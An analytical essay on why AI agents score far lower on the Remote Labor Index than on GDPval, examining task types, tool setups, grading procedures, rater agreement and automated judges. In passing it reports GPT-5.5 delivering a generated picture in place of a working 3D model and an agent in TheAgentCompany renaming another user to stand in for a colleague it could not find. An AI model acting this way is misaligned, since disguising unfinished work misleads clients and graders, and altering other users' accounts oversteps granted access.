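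Another client wants a one-minute/approximately one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voice-over. The animator must invent every scene, draw it in a flat, simple style and time it to the speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at this project, or a very similar one, in 2025. The Center found that the newer models' videos looked noticeably better, moved more smoothly and followed the voice-over more closely.

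In the remaining example, the floor plan with the redesigned bathroom, the client wanted photorealistic renders. Software calculates these pictures from a 3D model, so they show the room as designed. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, and it delivered a picture from an image generator instead. A builder could not take measurements from the picture, and the client could not see the same room from another angle. Someone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job well done, and an automated grader that never opened the 3D file might have given it a high score. Attractive pictures are weak evidence that an agent can do architectural work.

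Fable 5's floor plan and 3D model were the best of the three AI versions, but the Center judged that none of Fable 5's work on these three projects would be accepted as finished.

### Computer use and 3D work in late 2026

In its July announcement, the Center said agents were still weakest at operating professional software. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and promoted its ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several relevant tests.

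| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right button or menu in a screenshot of professional software | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Carry out tasks in desktop software, with credit for partial success | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Read printed sheet music (1 is a perfect copy) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
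| Internal design tasks | OpenAI's own set of design assignments | 47.4% | 50.0% |

Astra was also faster. In OpenAI's simulations, it took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The largest jump is in reading sheet music. The Center gave transcribing music as one example of work that people do quickly but models still could not do in July. However, transcribing a recording requires identifying the notes by ear, which is a different skill from reading them off a page.

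Three models have scores on both BenchCAD and RLI, so we can see whether better CAD skills lead to more finished projects. The RLI figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra date from October.

| Model | BenchCAD | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 67.5% | 15.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 20.8% |

From the first model to the last, the failure rate fell from about a third to 4% on BenchCAD, but only from 84% to 79% on RLI. The comparison is rough because the two Claude models took a modified version of BenchCAD. CAD skills also matter for only a limited part of RLI, since 3D modelling, architecture and product design together make up only about a quarter of its projects.

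Still, the contrast suggests that agents now fail mostly at something other than constructing shapes. A ring can match the specified dimensions exactly but look poorly designed. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, Astra improved by less than three points, although it had become much better at handling software. That could mean design judgement improves more slowly than tool use, but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it scored the design tasks.

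### Does the gap shrink for similar work?

The best way to find out would be to compare GDPval's scores with the pass rate on RLI's office-like projects, but neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the Center for AI Safety seems to have published pass rates by category. Patwardhan and colleagues chart GDPval win rates by occupation and file type, but there are only five public tasks per occupation, so the results for film editors or engineers would be weak evidence about media work in general.

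According to the published totals, GPT-5 passed four RLI projects. Even if all four were office-like, RLI would have to contain only about ten such projects for GPT-5's success rate on them to match its 39% on GDPval. That is barely one for each of the nine office-like categories.

Mazeika and colleagues' description of the successes makes even that unlikely. They call the successful projects predominantly creative, so at most 12 of the 25 passes were for other kinds of work. The nine office-like categories contain at least nine projects, which makes at least 54 attempts by the six agents. Their average pass rate on office-like work was therefore at most

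12/54 ≈ 22%.

If RLI has 30 such projects, which seems more realistic, the limit falls to 12/180, or about 7%. Both figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and they average over agents of different strength. "Predominantly" also doesn't give an exact count. But the higher limit is well above the 1.7% that GPT-5 achieved on the whole benchmark, so comparing similar work could make the gap much smaller, though it probably would not close it.

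Newer models can't yet be compared on both tests, because OpenAI has stopped reporting GDPval scores. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. On RLI, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed 51 projects by October, enough for a breakdown by category to show whether its successes are concentrated in a few.

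ChatGPT agent did far better on Toloka's data collection and market research than on RLI. The kind of work very likely explains a good part of the difference, although Toloka's standard was also more lenient. But Claude Opus 5.5 did hardly better on DAYJOB's office work than on RLI. So even without videos or 3D models, RLI could still produce scores far below GDPval's if its standard for passing were strict enough.

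## Tools, budget and instructions given to the AI

Researchers tested GPT-5 on both GDPval and RLI in 2025, but gave it different tools and instructions. On GDPval, it could search the web and run its own programs in a well-equipped workspace. On RLI, it worked at a command line and had separate generators for images, speech and video. Some of the gap between its two scores could therefore come from these differences in setup.

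Missing software or too little time can hold back even an excellent model. If the session ends while the earbuds clips are still rendering, the project fails just as it would if the model couldn't do the work at all. A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, tools, budget and instructions. Researchers call the effort they put into these things to get a model's best performance *elicitation*.

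Sometimes a score reflects answers from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt, evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or have Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In one collection of tests, Fable 5 fell back on Opus 4.8 for about 8% of tasks. Freelance design work probably triggers the safeguards less often.

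### GDPval's setup and experiments

Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. They installed more than a hundred software libraries, the free office suite LibreOffice and a library for computer-aided design. They used Claude through its ordinary app because the app had a new feature for creating and analysing files.

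Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable that OpenAI ran Claude in the Claude app, since that matches what the app's users get, but think Claude might have done better in a coding agent. They found no details of how OpenAI ran Gemini and Grok. GDPval's 2025 ranking therefore compares models in different products, and Claude's lead on formatted files may be partly due to the app's file feature.

OpenAI also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and higher effort improved the results.

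The improved prompt that spelled out professional standards also required GPT-5 to check its work before submitting it. GPT-5 had to look at every page, write small programs to find faults such as blank pages, match each instruction in the request to part of the deliverable, and open the final files to make sure they worked. If it found a formatting fault, it had to fix it and repeat the checks.

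GPT-5's win rate rose by five points after a prompt increased visual inspection from 15% to 97% of runs. That gain would close more than half of the gap between its 39% and Claude's 47.6%, although Claude might have gained from the same prompt.

The researchers also tried best-of-four sampling, in which GPT-5 produces four deliverables for the same task and a second copy of GPT-5 picks one. In theory, this could help enormously. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of matching the expert's work, the chance that at least one of the four did so would be

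1 − 0.61⁴ ≈ 86%.

The real gain must be smaller, because a model that misreads a request once is likely to misread it again, and the second copy won't always pick the best version. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report this gain separately.

### RLI's setup in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues used three kinds of setup. Manus and ChatGPT agent were commercial products with their own tools, and the researchers added almost nothing to them. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command line in a scaffold called OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a simulated desktop built by Scale AI, where it could take screenshots, control the mouse and keyboard, edit files and run commands.

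GPT-5 passed four projects using the command line and two using the desktop, and the published score is the command-line result. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a desktop, but with so few passes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two setups may also have had different tools. Scale Labs writes that all agents had the media generators, but Mazeika and colleagues' detailed description mentions them only for OpenHands.

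The instructions differed too. On the advice of early users, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files and check their quality. OpenAI had prompted GPT-5 to do much the same. Claude passed five projects, the same number as Grok 4, which was not given this instruction.

No agent reached the $30 spending limit, so a higher one would have made no difference. The average deliverable cost $2.34. Time may have mattered more, since desktop sessions ended after an hour by default. The low spending could mean that agents ran out of time or that they stopped early, treating the work as finished.

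Brand and Burnham suspected that this first round understated what the models could do, because of the time limit and because the agents had little relevant software. The desktop ran on Linux, which rules out professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives.

### The setup of July 2026

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had changed nearly everything about how it ran the agents.

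| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Commercial agents, OpenHands or Scale AI's desktop | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's |
| Software | Little relevant software installed in advance | Over 30 professional applications |
| Time per project | One hour by default on the desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
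| Review before submission | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second agent |

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that programmers use every day. The Center added a tool that let them take a screenshot of a desktop, click or type, and take another screenshot to see the result. The software included Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Projects that needed heavy computation, such as rendering, also got an A100, a powerful graphics processor. The desktop ran on Linux, so agents had to use GIMP where a freelancer might use Photoshop.

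The Center found the second agent especially useful because the first tended to overrate its own output. In this *worker-critic loop*, the critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief. The worker then revised the deliverable, and they repeated this until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out.

A critic can transform a low score even if it rarely helps. Suppose an agent passes 5% of projects on its own, and one failure in twenty has a fault that the critic notices and the worker can fix. The pass rate becomes

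5% + 95% × 5% ≈ 9.8%,

almost double. On a test where the agent already passes 39%, the same critic would add only about three points. Improvements to the setup can therefore look dramatic on RLI and modest on GDPval even when they help equally often.

The critic is also fallible. GPT-5.5's generated picture of a bathroom got through this loop. Either the critic missed the malformed 3D model, or the budget ran out before the worker could fix it.

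### Better models or a better setup?

The best result rose from six projects to 38 between October 2025 and July 2026. Both the models and the setup changed over that period, so it is unclear from the rise alone how much each contributed. Some comparisons on the leaderboard are more informative.

| Comparison | What changed | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, desktop and command line | Scaffold, possibly media tools | 2 and 4 |
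| GPT-5.2, default and medium reasoning effort | Reasoning effort | 5 and 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Model, time limit, software | 5 and 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Model and most of the setup | 10 and 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Model and spending limit | 20 and 38 |

The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best evidence for the effect of a better model. Both had the same scaffold, software, time limit and type of critic, but Fable 5 passed 18 more projects, which is more than half of the total rise of 32.

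Fable 5 had three times as much money to spend per project, which probably explains little of its lead, though it may have paid for some additional revisions. The Center raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), and it set both limits so that agents would not reach them on too many projects.

The other 14 projects in the rise, from Manus's six to Opus 4.8's 20, are harder to explain. The Center and Scale AI told Brand and Burnham that they had already extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still passed only nine projects, four more than Sonnet 4.5. More time and software therefore did not help the models of late 2025 very much. If the setup caused a large part of the later rise, it is more likely that the critic was the reason, or that newer models were better at using the same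 software.

The obvious experiment is to run an old model in the new setup. Manus is a complete product, so it wouldn't fit into Claude Code, but Sonnet 4.5 might. It passed five projects in 2025. If it passed *x* projects in the July setup, its distance from Fable 5 would split into two parts:

38 − 5 = (38 − *x*) + (*x* − 5).

The first part is the effect of the newer model, and the second is the effect of the setup. If *x* were 12, for example, the newer model would account for 26 of the 33 projects and the setup for seven.

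Even this result could mislead, because a weak model may be unable to use Blender or act on a critic's comments. Running Fable 5 in the 2025 setup might give a different answer. If it passed 15 projects there, the newer model would have added ten to Sonnet 4.5's five, and the new setup would have added the other 23. Both splits would be correct, but they would differ because the better model and the better setup each make the other more useful, so nobody could say what share of the rise came from the model alone. Removing the critic, the extra time and the software one at a time would at least show which parts of the setup matter. The Center hasn't published any of these experiments, though it plans to study the effect of spending.

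Gains since July probably come more from the models. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on RLI, or 99 of the 240 projects, in comparisons Anthropic published in November. If Fable 5.2 worked under roughly the July conditions, the newer model accounts for nearly all of the rise from 38. But Hinchcliffe cautions that RLI results depend on the particular tools and evaluation conditions, and these may have changed again.

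Conditions also change under a fixed spending limit, because an agent can do more work for the same money when prices fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model costs $40 per million output tokens, less than its predecessor. At that price, $150 buys at most 3.75 million output tokens, and fewer in practice because the limit also covers the files and screenshots the agent reads.

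### Did the 2025 scores understate what AI could do?

There is a fairly strong case that the limits placed on the agents hurt their results. Agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, while clients had paid freelancers an average of $633 for the same projects. Some agents had an hour for work that included 3D animation, and nobody reviewed their drafts. A human professional might also have delivered something unfinished under the same conditions.

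One reply is that the scores reflected what customers could buy. Mazeika and colleagues ran Manus and ChatGPT agent much as their makers sold them. Manus passed six projects and ChatGPT agent passed three. Of the later versions of Manus, 1.5 passed six and 1.6 Max passed seven. A firm that gave its freelance work to the best commercial agent in autumn 2025 would have been disappointed, even if the underlying models could have done more in a better setup.

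This reply applies to the two products but not to the other four agents. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in the researchers' own scaffolds, which no customer was buying, so their scores measure neither a product nor the models' full ability. The 2.5% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a client could get in 2025, but it is probably too low as a measure of what the models could do.

The July 2026 scores come closer to measuring ability. The Center describes its scaffolds as close to how people use the models, which is true of Claude Code and Codex, but most users don't have a second agent criticising every draft or a day of computing time per project. Comparing Manus's 2.5% with Fable 5's 15.8% therefore probably exaggerates how much the models improved, because Manus was tested as a product, while Fable 5 was tested in a setup meant to get the best from the model.

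Most of the gap between RLI and GDPval scores remains even after a very generous allowance for the setup. If the 2025 models had matched Claude Opus 4.8 when given its tools, time and critic, the best RLI score in 2025 would have been 8.3%, less than a fifth of Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval. Even if they had somehow matched Fable 5, they would have reached only a third of Opus 4.1's score. Equally good elicitation on GDPval would probably have raised its scores too, because the models there also had no critic, and GPT-5 scored higher when it checked its work more carefully.

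## How the finished work is judged

RLI's scores could be lower than GDPval's simply because its graders are stricter. One person may accept a floor plan that another would reject. In 2025 people judged the work on both tests, but each test used a different procedure.

### The two procedures

On GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues found that these experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, more than a quarter of the time the work itself takes.

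The researchers removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style, so some graders may have guessed where each file came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

On RLI, an evaluator read the brief and looked at the human's deliverable first, to see what a finished job looks like. The evaluator then opened the AI's files, chose one of three verdicts and justified it in writing:

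1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the human's or is much worse in quality, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and the AI's work is better overall.

Three evaluators judged the work, and the majority decided. A verdict of 2 or 3 counted as a pass. Each evaluator had a soft limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average.

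The formula is almost the same on both tests, since each counts wins and ties against a single human deliverable. One small difference is that GDPval's score averages the verdicts of individual graders, whereas on RLI the majority decides. If GPT-5 had a 39% chance with each grader on every GDPval task, a majority of three would favour it in

3 × 0.39² − 2 × 0.39³ ≈ 34%

of tasks. That is only five points lower, so the gap must come from somewhere else.

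### Which graders were stricter?

GDPval's graders had to say which deliverable was better, so if a grader would have used GPT-5's report but slightly preferred the expert's, GPT-5 lost. RLI's evaluators had more leeway. When training them, Mazeika and colleagues described a "zone of acceptable error" in which the AI's version could have minor flaws or lack something unimportant if the human's version did too. RLI's three verdicts also don't clearly cover work that is slightly worse than the human's but still acceptable, so a generous evaluator could pass it.

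RLI seems to be the more lenient test in this respect, because it asks whether the work is acceptable, while GDPval asks which work graders prefer. If GDPval's graders had asked only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80% instead of 39%, judging by how other experts rated the work that lost. The difference in standards therefore makes the gap between the two tests' scores harder to explain. However, the 80% may be generous, because it is easier to call a report acceptable than to pay for it.

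The lack of blinding on RLI could have worked against the AI. The evaluators knew which deliverable was the AI's, and their training covered typical AI faults, such as garbled text in pictures. People who expect faults may look harder for them, or forgive the same fault in a human's work. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe a blind version, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't have mattered much for the worst failures of 2025, such as empty folders, which evaluators would also have rejected from a human.

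RLI's evaluators may also have had less relevant expertise. Mazeika and colleagues call them "trained workers and subject experts" without giving the proportions, while Scale Labs calls them all trained experts. Someone with no training in architecture can see that two pictures show different houses, but may not notice that a staircase is too steep. Evaluators without expertise would therefore approve some bad work, which would raise the score. The short evaluations could have the same effect, since 11.4 minutes is less than 2% of the time a freelancer took on the median project. Mazeika and colleagues thought this was enough time because the AI's errors were often glaring, and they expected better work to take longer to judge. Hasty approval is a greater risk now that the best agent passes about 51 projects instead of six.

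The researchers checked for both kinds of mistake. They reviewed every pass themselves. Two of them also judged the AI's work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Finding no errors in 50 cases does not prove that there are none. The highest error rate *x* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *x*)⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *x* ≈ 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly failed that many projects, Manus's true automation rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%, still far below 47.6%. The check only shows that the evaluators applied the standard as the researchers intended, though, not that real clients would be as demanding.

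### What would a second professional score?

Either score is hard to interpret without knowing how a second human professional would do on the same tasks. Neither Patwardhan and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues seem to have published that result.

For GDPval, the likely answer is close to 50%, perhaps a little less because the first expert also wrote the request.

It is much less certain how a second freelancer would score on RLI. The score might be well above 50%, because evaluators tolerate small differences. But the reference deliverables are samples that freelancers chose to sell, and people tend to show their better work. If each freelancer picked the best of three similar pieces, a new piece by someone equally skilled would be the best of the four, and so beat the reference, only 25% of the time. As another hint, Toloka's freelancers produced acceptable work on 53.2% of their tasks,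 although they didn't have to match an existing version.

A human score of around 50% on RLI would therefore not be surprising, but it can't explain the gap in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached roughly 95% of the likely human score on GDPval. For Manus's 2.5% on RLI to be the same share of the human score, human professionals would have to fail about 97% of the projects. That is hard to believe, because freelancers have already completed and sold these jobs.

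The human score matters more for the results of late 2026. If it is 50%, Claude Opus 5.5's 21.25% is more than two fifths of the human level, and an agent that becomes as good as a freelancer should not be expected to score close to 100%. Measuring the human score by having new freelancers redo 50 projects would cost only about $32,000, at the average project price of $633.

### Why 94.4% agreement is less impressive than it sounds

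Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71% of the time, while Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement for RLI's automation rate. Most of this difference arises because the AI failed nearly everything in RLI, not because RLI's evaluators were more reliable.

Imagine two graders who never open the files and each pass 2.5% of projects at random. They agree whenever both pass a project or both fail it, which happens

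0.025² + 0.975² ≈ 95.1%

of the time. They would appear slightly more reliable than RLI's real evaluators. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* expected by chance:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues report no kappa for the automation rate. They give a chance level only for the evaluations that compare two AI deliverables. Evaluators agreed in 56.9% of those comparisons, against 33.0% for random choices, which works out to a kappa of 0.36.

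The published figures for the automation rate allow an estimate of the limits on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Pairs of evaluators disagreed in 5.6% of cases. If evaluators were equally strict on average, only the first of a pair passed the work in 2.8% of cases, and only the second did in another 2.8%. A majority of evaluators passed the work 1.7% of the time on average for the six agents of 2025. Both members of a pair passed it at most that often and at least a third as often. Under that assumption, each evaluator passed between 3.4% and 4.5% of the deliverables, and kappa was between about 0.14 and 0.35.

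These limits assume that the agreement figure refers to pass-or-fail verdicts on typical projects. They could also be somewhat too low, because the researchers may have overturned some passes in their review. That review of every pass was important because the evaluators probably agreed about the many obvious failures but much less about which few deliverables were good enough. By the same calculation, averaging individual verdicts, as on GDPval, would have raised the six agents' average score from 1.7% to 4.5% at most.

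For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues used a measure of agreement with partial credit. A grader's verdict *H* is 1 if the AI's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, and the agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

If one grader records a win and the other a tie, that counts as half agreement. The researchers considered kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, less suitable because these verdicts are ordered, although a weighted version of kappa exists for ordered verdicts. GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons, tied 3.3% and lost the rest. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 53% of the time, so 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37. That kappa is approximate because the 71% is an average over all the models.

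After this correction, RLI's 23-point advantage disappears, and GDPval's graders may have been more consistent. Agreement on GDPval was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on RLI to fall as AI improved. With a pass rate of 21.25%, random graders would agree only 67% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would now be an excellent result. Scale Labs does not seem to have published a newer agreement figure.

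Random errors by graders also pull a win-or-tie rate towards 50%, which could raise the weaker side's score. If every GDPval comparison had a right answer and all graders were equally likely to get it wrong, 71% agreement would imply an error rate of about 18%. Correcting for those errors would lower GPT-5's score from 39% to about 33%, but Claude Opus 4.1's only from 47.6% to about 46%. Unreliable grading therefore does not explain why the best GDPval score was so high.

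### How a rubric can turn 65% into 1%

The scoring rule can change the impression far more than inconsistent graders can. Suppose a deliverable has to meet ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, its average score is 65%. If it has to meet all ten, its score is

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

The work is the same in both cases, but one score suggests a useful assistant and the other a hopeless one.

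One example is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in 2026 by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open Source Long Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to read eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. An agent that misses one criterion fails the task.

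Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, has its own version of this benchmark with 120 private tasks. In July, Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks, according to the company's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). A later version also gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false or unfounded statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

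| Model | Criteria met | Headline score | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model but scored less than half as much as Astra for Law, probably because it made up far more. Someone who saw only the share of criteria met would choose the wrong model for a law firm.

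As on DAYJOB, however, mistakes are concentrated in some tasks, so a calculation that assumes they are independent exaggerates the effect. The median rubric has 55 criteria, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If Astra for Law met each one independently 94.4% of the time, it would pass about 4% of tasks, but its headline score is 20.8% even with the additional penalty for hallucinations.

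Artificial Analysis also publishes scores that allow one or two missed criteria. Whether one miss should fail the work depends on what was missed. A lawyer can add a missing date in a minute, but overlooking a contract that lets the target company's biggest customer leave could ruin an acquisition.

Neither GDPval's nor RLI's headline score comes from a rubric. But RLI's evaluators could still apply something like an all-or-nothing rule, because one serious flaw is enough to fail a project. For example, if a project calls for five animated clips of earbuds and the stem doesn't slide out in the battery-swap clip, that clip is useless to the client, however good the other four are. GDPval's graders, by contrast, could weigh a weak section against a strong one, and the expert's version might have weak sections too.

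This could explain a meaningful part of the gap, but the published results don't show how much. A report with a flaw that makes it unusable should also lose on GDPval, unless the expert's report is just as bad. The most direct test would be to have evaluators judge GDPval's deliverables with RLI's three verdicts. If GPT-5 still got around 40%, the judging method could not be the main reason for the gap.

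### AI models as graders

Human grading takes so much time that having an AI model do it instead is appealing. If each of the nearly 2,000 comparisons per model on GDPval took 109 minutes, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, although experts are probably quicker when they see a task again. Evaluating every RLI project three times takes about 137 hours in total at the 2025 pace.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below how often experts agreed with each other. The gap looks bigger after accounting for chance, because random verdicts on GPT-5's work would reach 53% agreement. Experts beat that rate by about 17 points and the automated grader by about 12, so the grader reproduced only around 70% of the agreement that was not due to chance.

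The grader also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python. They still recommend human experts as the main method of grading.

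The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge for RLI, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned the judge on four earlier models, setting a single threshold so that it would pass about as many of their deliverables as the human evaluators had, and then tested it on two newer models.

| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
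|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None, because of the tuning |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

If graded by the automated judge, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to do better than Fable 5 did when graded by human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because there were few models and the two newest stood out clearly.

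The judge passed bad work from the newer models much more often. Even if it recognised every good deliverable by GPT-5.5, it must also have passed at least 12% of the bad ones to reach an overall pass rate of 17.9%. For the earlier models, it can't have passed more than about 3% of the bad ones. The Center's explanation is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. For example, an agent that can't use 3D software well won't discover that an attractive picture of a bathroom has no proper 3D model behind it.

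The change in setup may have contributed too. In the July tests, the critic agent had already helped remove faults that an AI could see, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones that AI judges miss. If this is right, automated judges will be least reliable for agents that use AI critics, as many of the best agents are likely to do. The Center could check this by running its judge on deliverables that GPT-5.5 made without a critic.

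### GDPval-AA

These problems matter for GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, which uses the 220 public tasks but no human graders. In the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone judged the work, comparing two models at a time, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* explains. The current version draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo ratings.

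Using judges from three companies should limit favouritism towards any one of them, but it doesn't help with faults that all three miss. The judges receive documents as text and images, so they may overlook problems that appear only when somebody uses a file, such as a spreadsheet whose totals don't update when a figure changes.

The meaning of the ratings has also changed. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June 2026 version set the human experts' work at about 1,000 points, so a rating above that meant the judges generally preferred the model's work to the experts'. That interpretation depends on AI judges comparing AI work fairly with human work, which the Center's judge failed to do for newer models. Artificial Analysis has since tied the scale to a model, fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

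Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so any of the three could be the best. Claude's rating means that the judges preferred its work to that of most other models. The rating can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against human experts, so it can't be compared with the series of those rates that runs from 47.6% in 2025 to GPT-5.5's 84.9%. Artificial Analysis no longer includes GDPval-AA in its overall index of model intelligence.

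Even the ranking of models may depend on how the judges work. None of the top 15 entries on GDPval-AA is an OpenAI model, yet OpenAI's models take the first three places on Artificial Analysis' legal benchmark, where a response with a serious false statement gets no credit for the task. Judges who compare two documents side by side may favor thoroughness and polish and miss some false statements. Or OpenAI's models may just be better at law than at the other occupations. Human experts could find out which by regrading a few hundred of the same pairs.

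## Simulated workplaces compared with commissioned projects

RLI consists mostly of jobs that freelancers did for clients, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the evaluation. This difference could also explain the gap, since real jobs may have awkward requirements that nobody would think to put in a test, and these would lower scores. Other evaluations make it possible to check this, because their tasks come from different sources and some of the same models attempted them.

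Researchers can test AI on professional work in four ways, each with drawbacks: they can invent a company, ask experts to write assignments, collect jobs that clients have already paid for, or use work that an organisation is doing anyway.

| Source of the tasks | Realism | Contact with colleagues | Automatic checking | Risk of leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented inside a simulated company | Real software, simplified business | AI models play the colleagues | Easiest, because researchers control every file and message | Nothing to find online until the researchers publish the tasks |
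| Written by experts for a test | Depends on what the experts remember to include | Usually none | Possible with a detailed rubric | Low if the tasks stay private |
| Past commissions | Somebody wanted the work and paid for it | Lost, because the original client is gone | Hard, since many different results may be acceptable | The freelancer or client may have put the work online |
| An organisation's current work | Highest, including house style and standards | Possible, but takes up staff time | Hardest, because staff have to judge the result | Low for work that nobody has finished yet |

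### A simulated software company

Frank Xu, Yufan Song and colleagues released the best-known simulated workplace, *TheAgentCompany*, in December 2024. The agent works as an employee of a small, made-up software company and has a browser, a command line and a code interpreter. The company runs its own copies of GitLab (for code), ownCloud (for documents), Plane (for project management) and RocketChat (for messages). The 175 tasks cover software development, project management, data science, human resources, finance and administration.

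In the simulated workplace, language models play the agent's colleagues. Each has a name, a job and some knowledge, and many of the tasks require the agent to ask a colleague for something. Neither GDPval nor RLI tests this kind of exchange. Still, a simulated colleague is easier to deal with than a real one, because it answers at once and has no deadlines of its own.

A simulation also lets agents make mistakes that would cause trouble in a real office. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

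Programs can check much of the work automatically, for example by looking for the right file in the right folder. Each task has several checkpoints worth points. If an agent earns *r* of a task's *R* points, its partial score is

½ × *r*/*R* + ½ × *c*,

where *c* is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 if it didn't. An unfinished task therefore earns less than half of the full score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the 2025 results, completing 30.3% of the tasks and averaging 39.3% with partial credit. The completed tasks account for 30.3 points of that average. The other 9 points come from the 69.7% of tasks it failed, so it averaged about 13% on those. Since the formula halves the credit for checkpoints, it had earned roughly a quarter of the available points on the failed tasks, so most of them were not near misses.

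The same model passed only 0.8% of RLI's projects, which fits the idea that real jobs are harder than simulated ones. But Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they had used fairly straightforward tasks and left out more creative ones because the results had to be checked automatically. Much of RLI is creative work, so the two tests differ in the type of work as well as in where the tasks came from.

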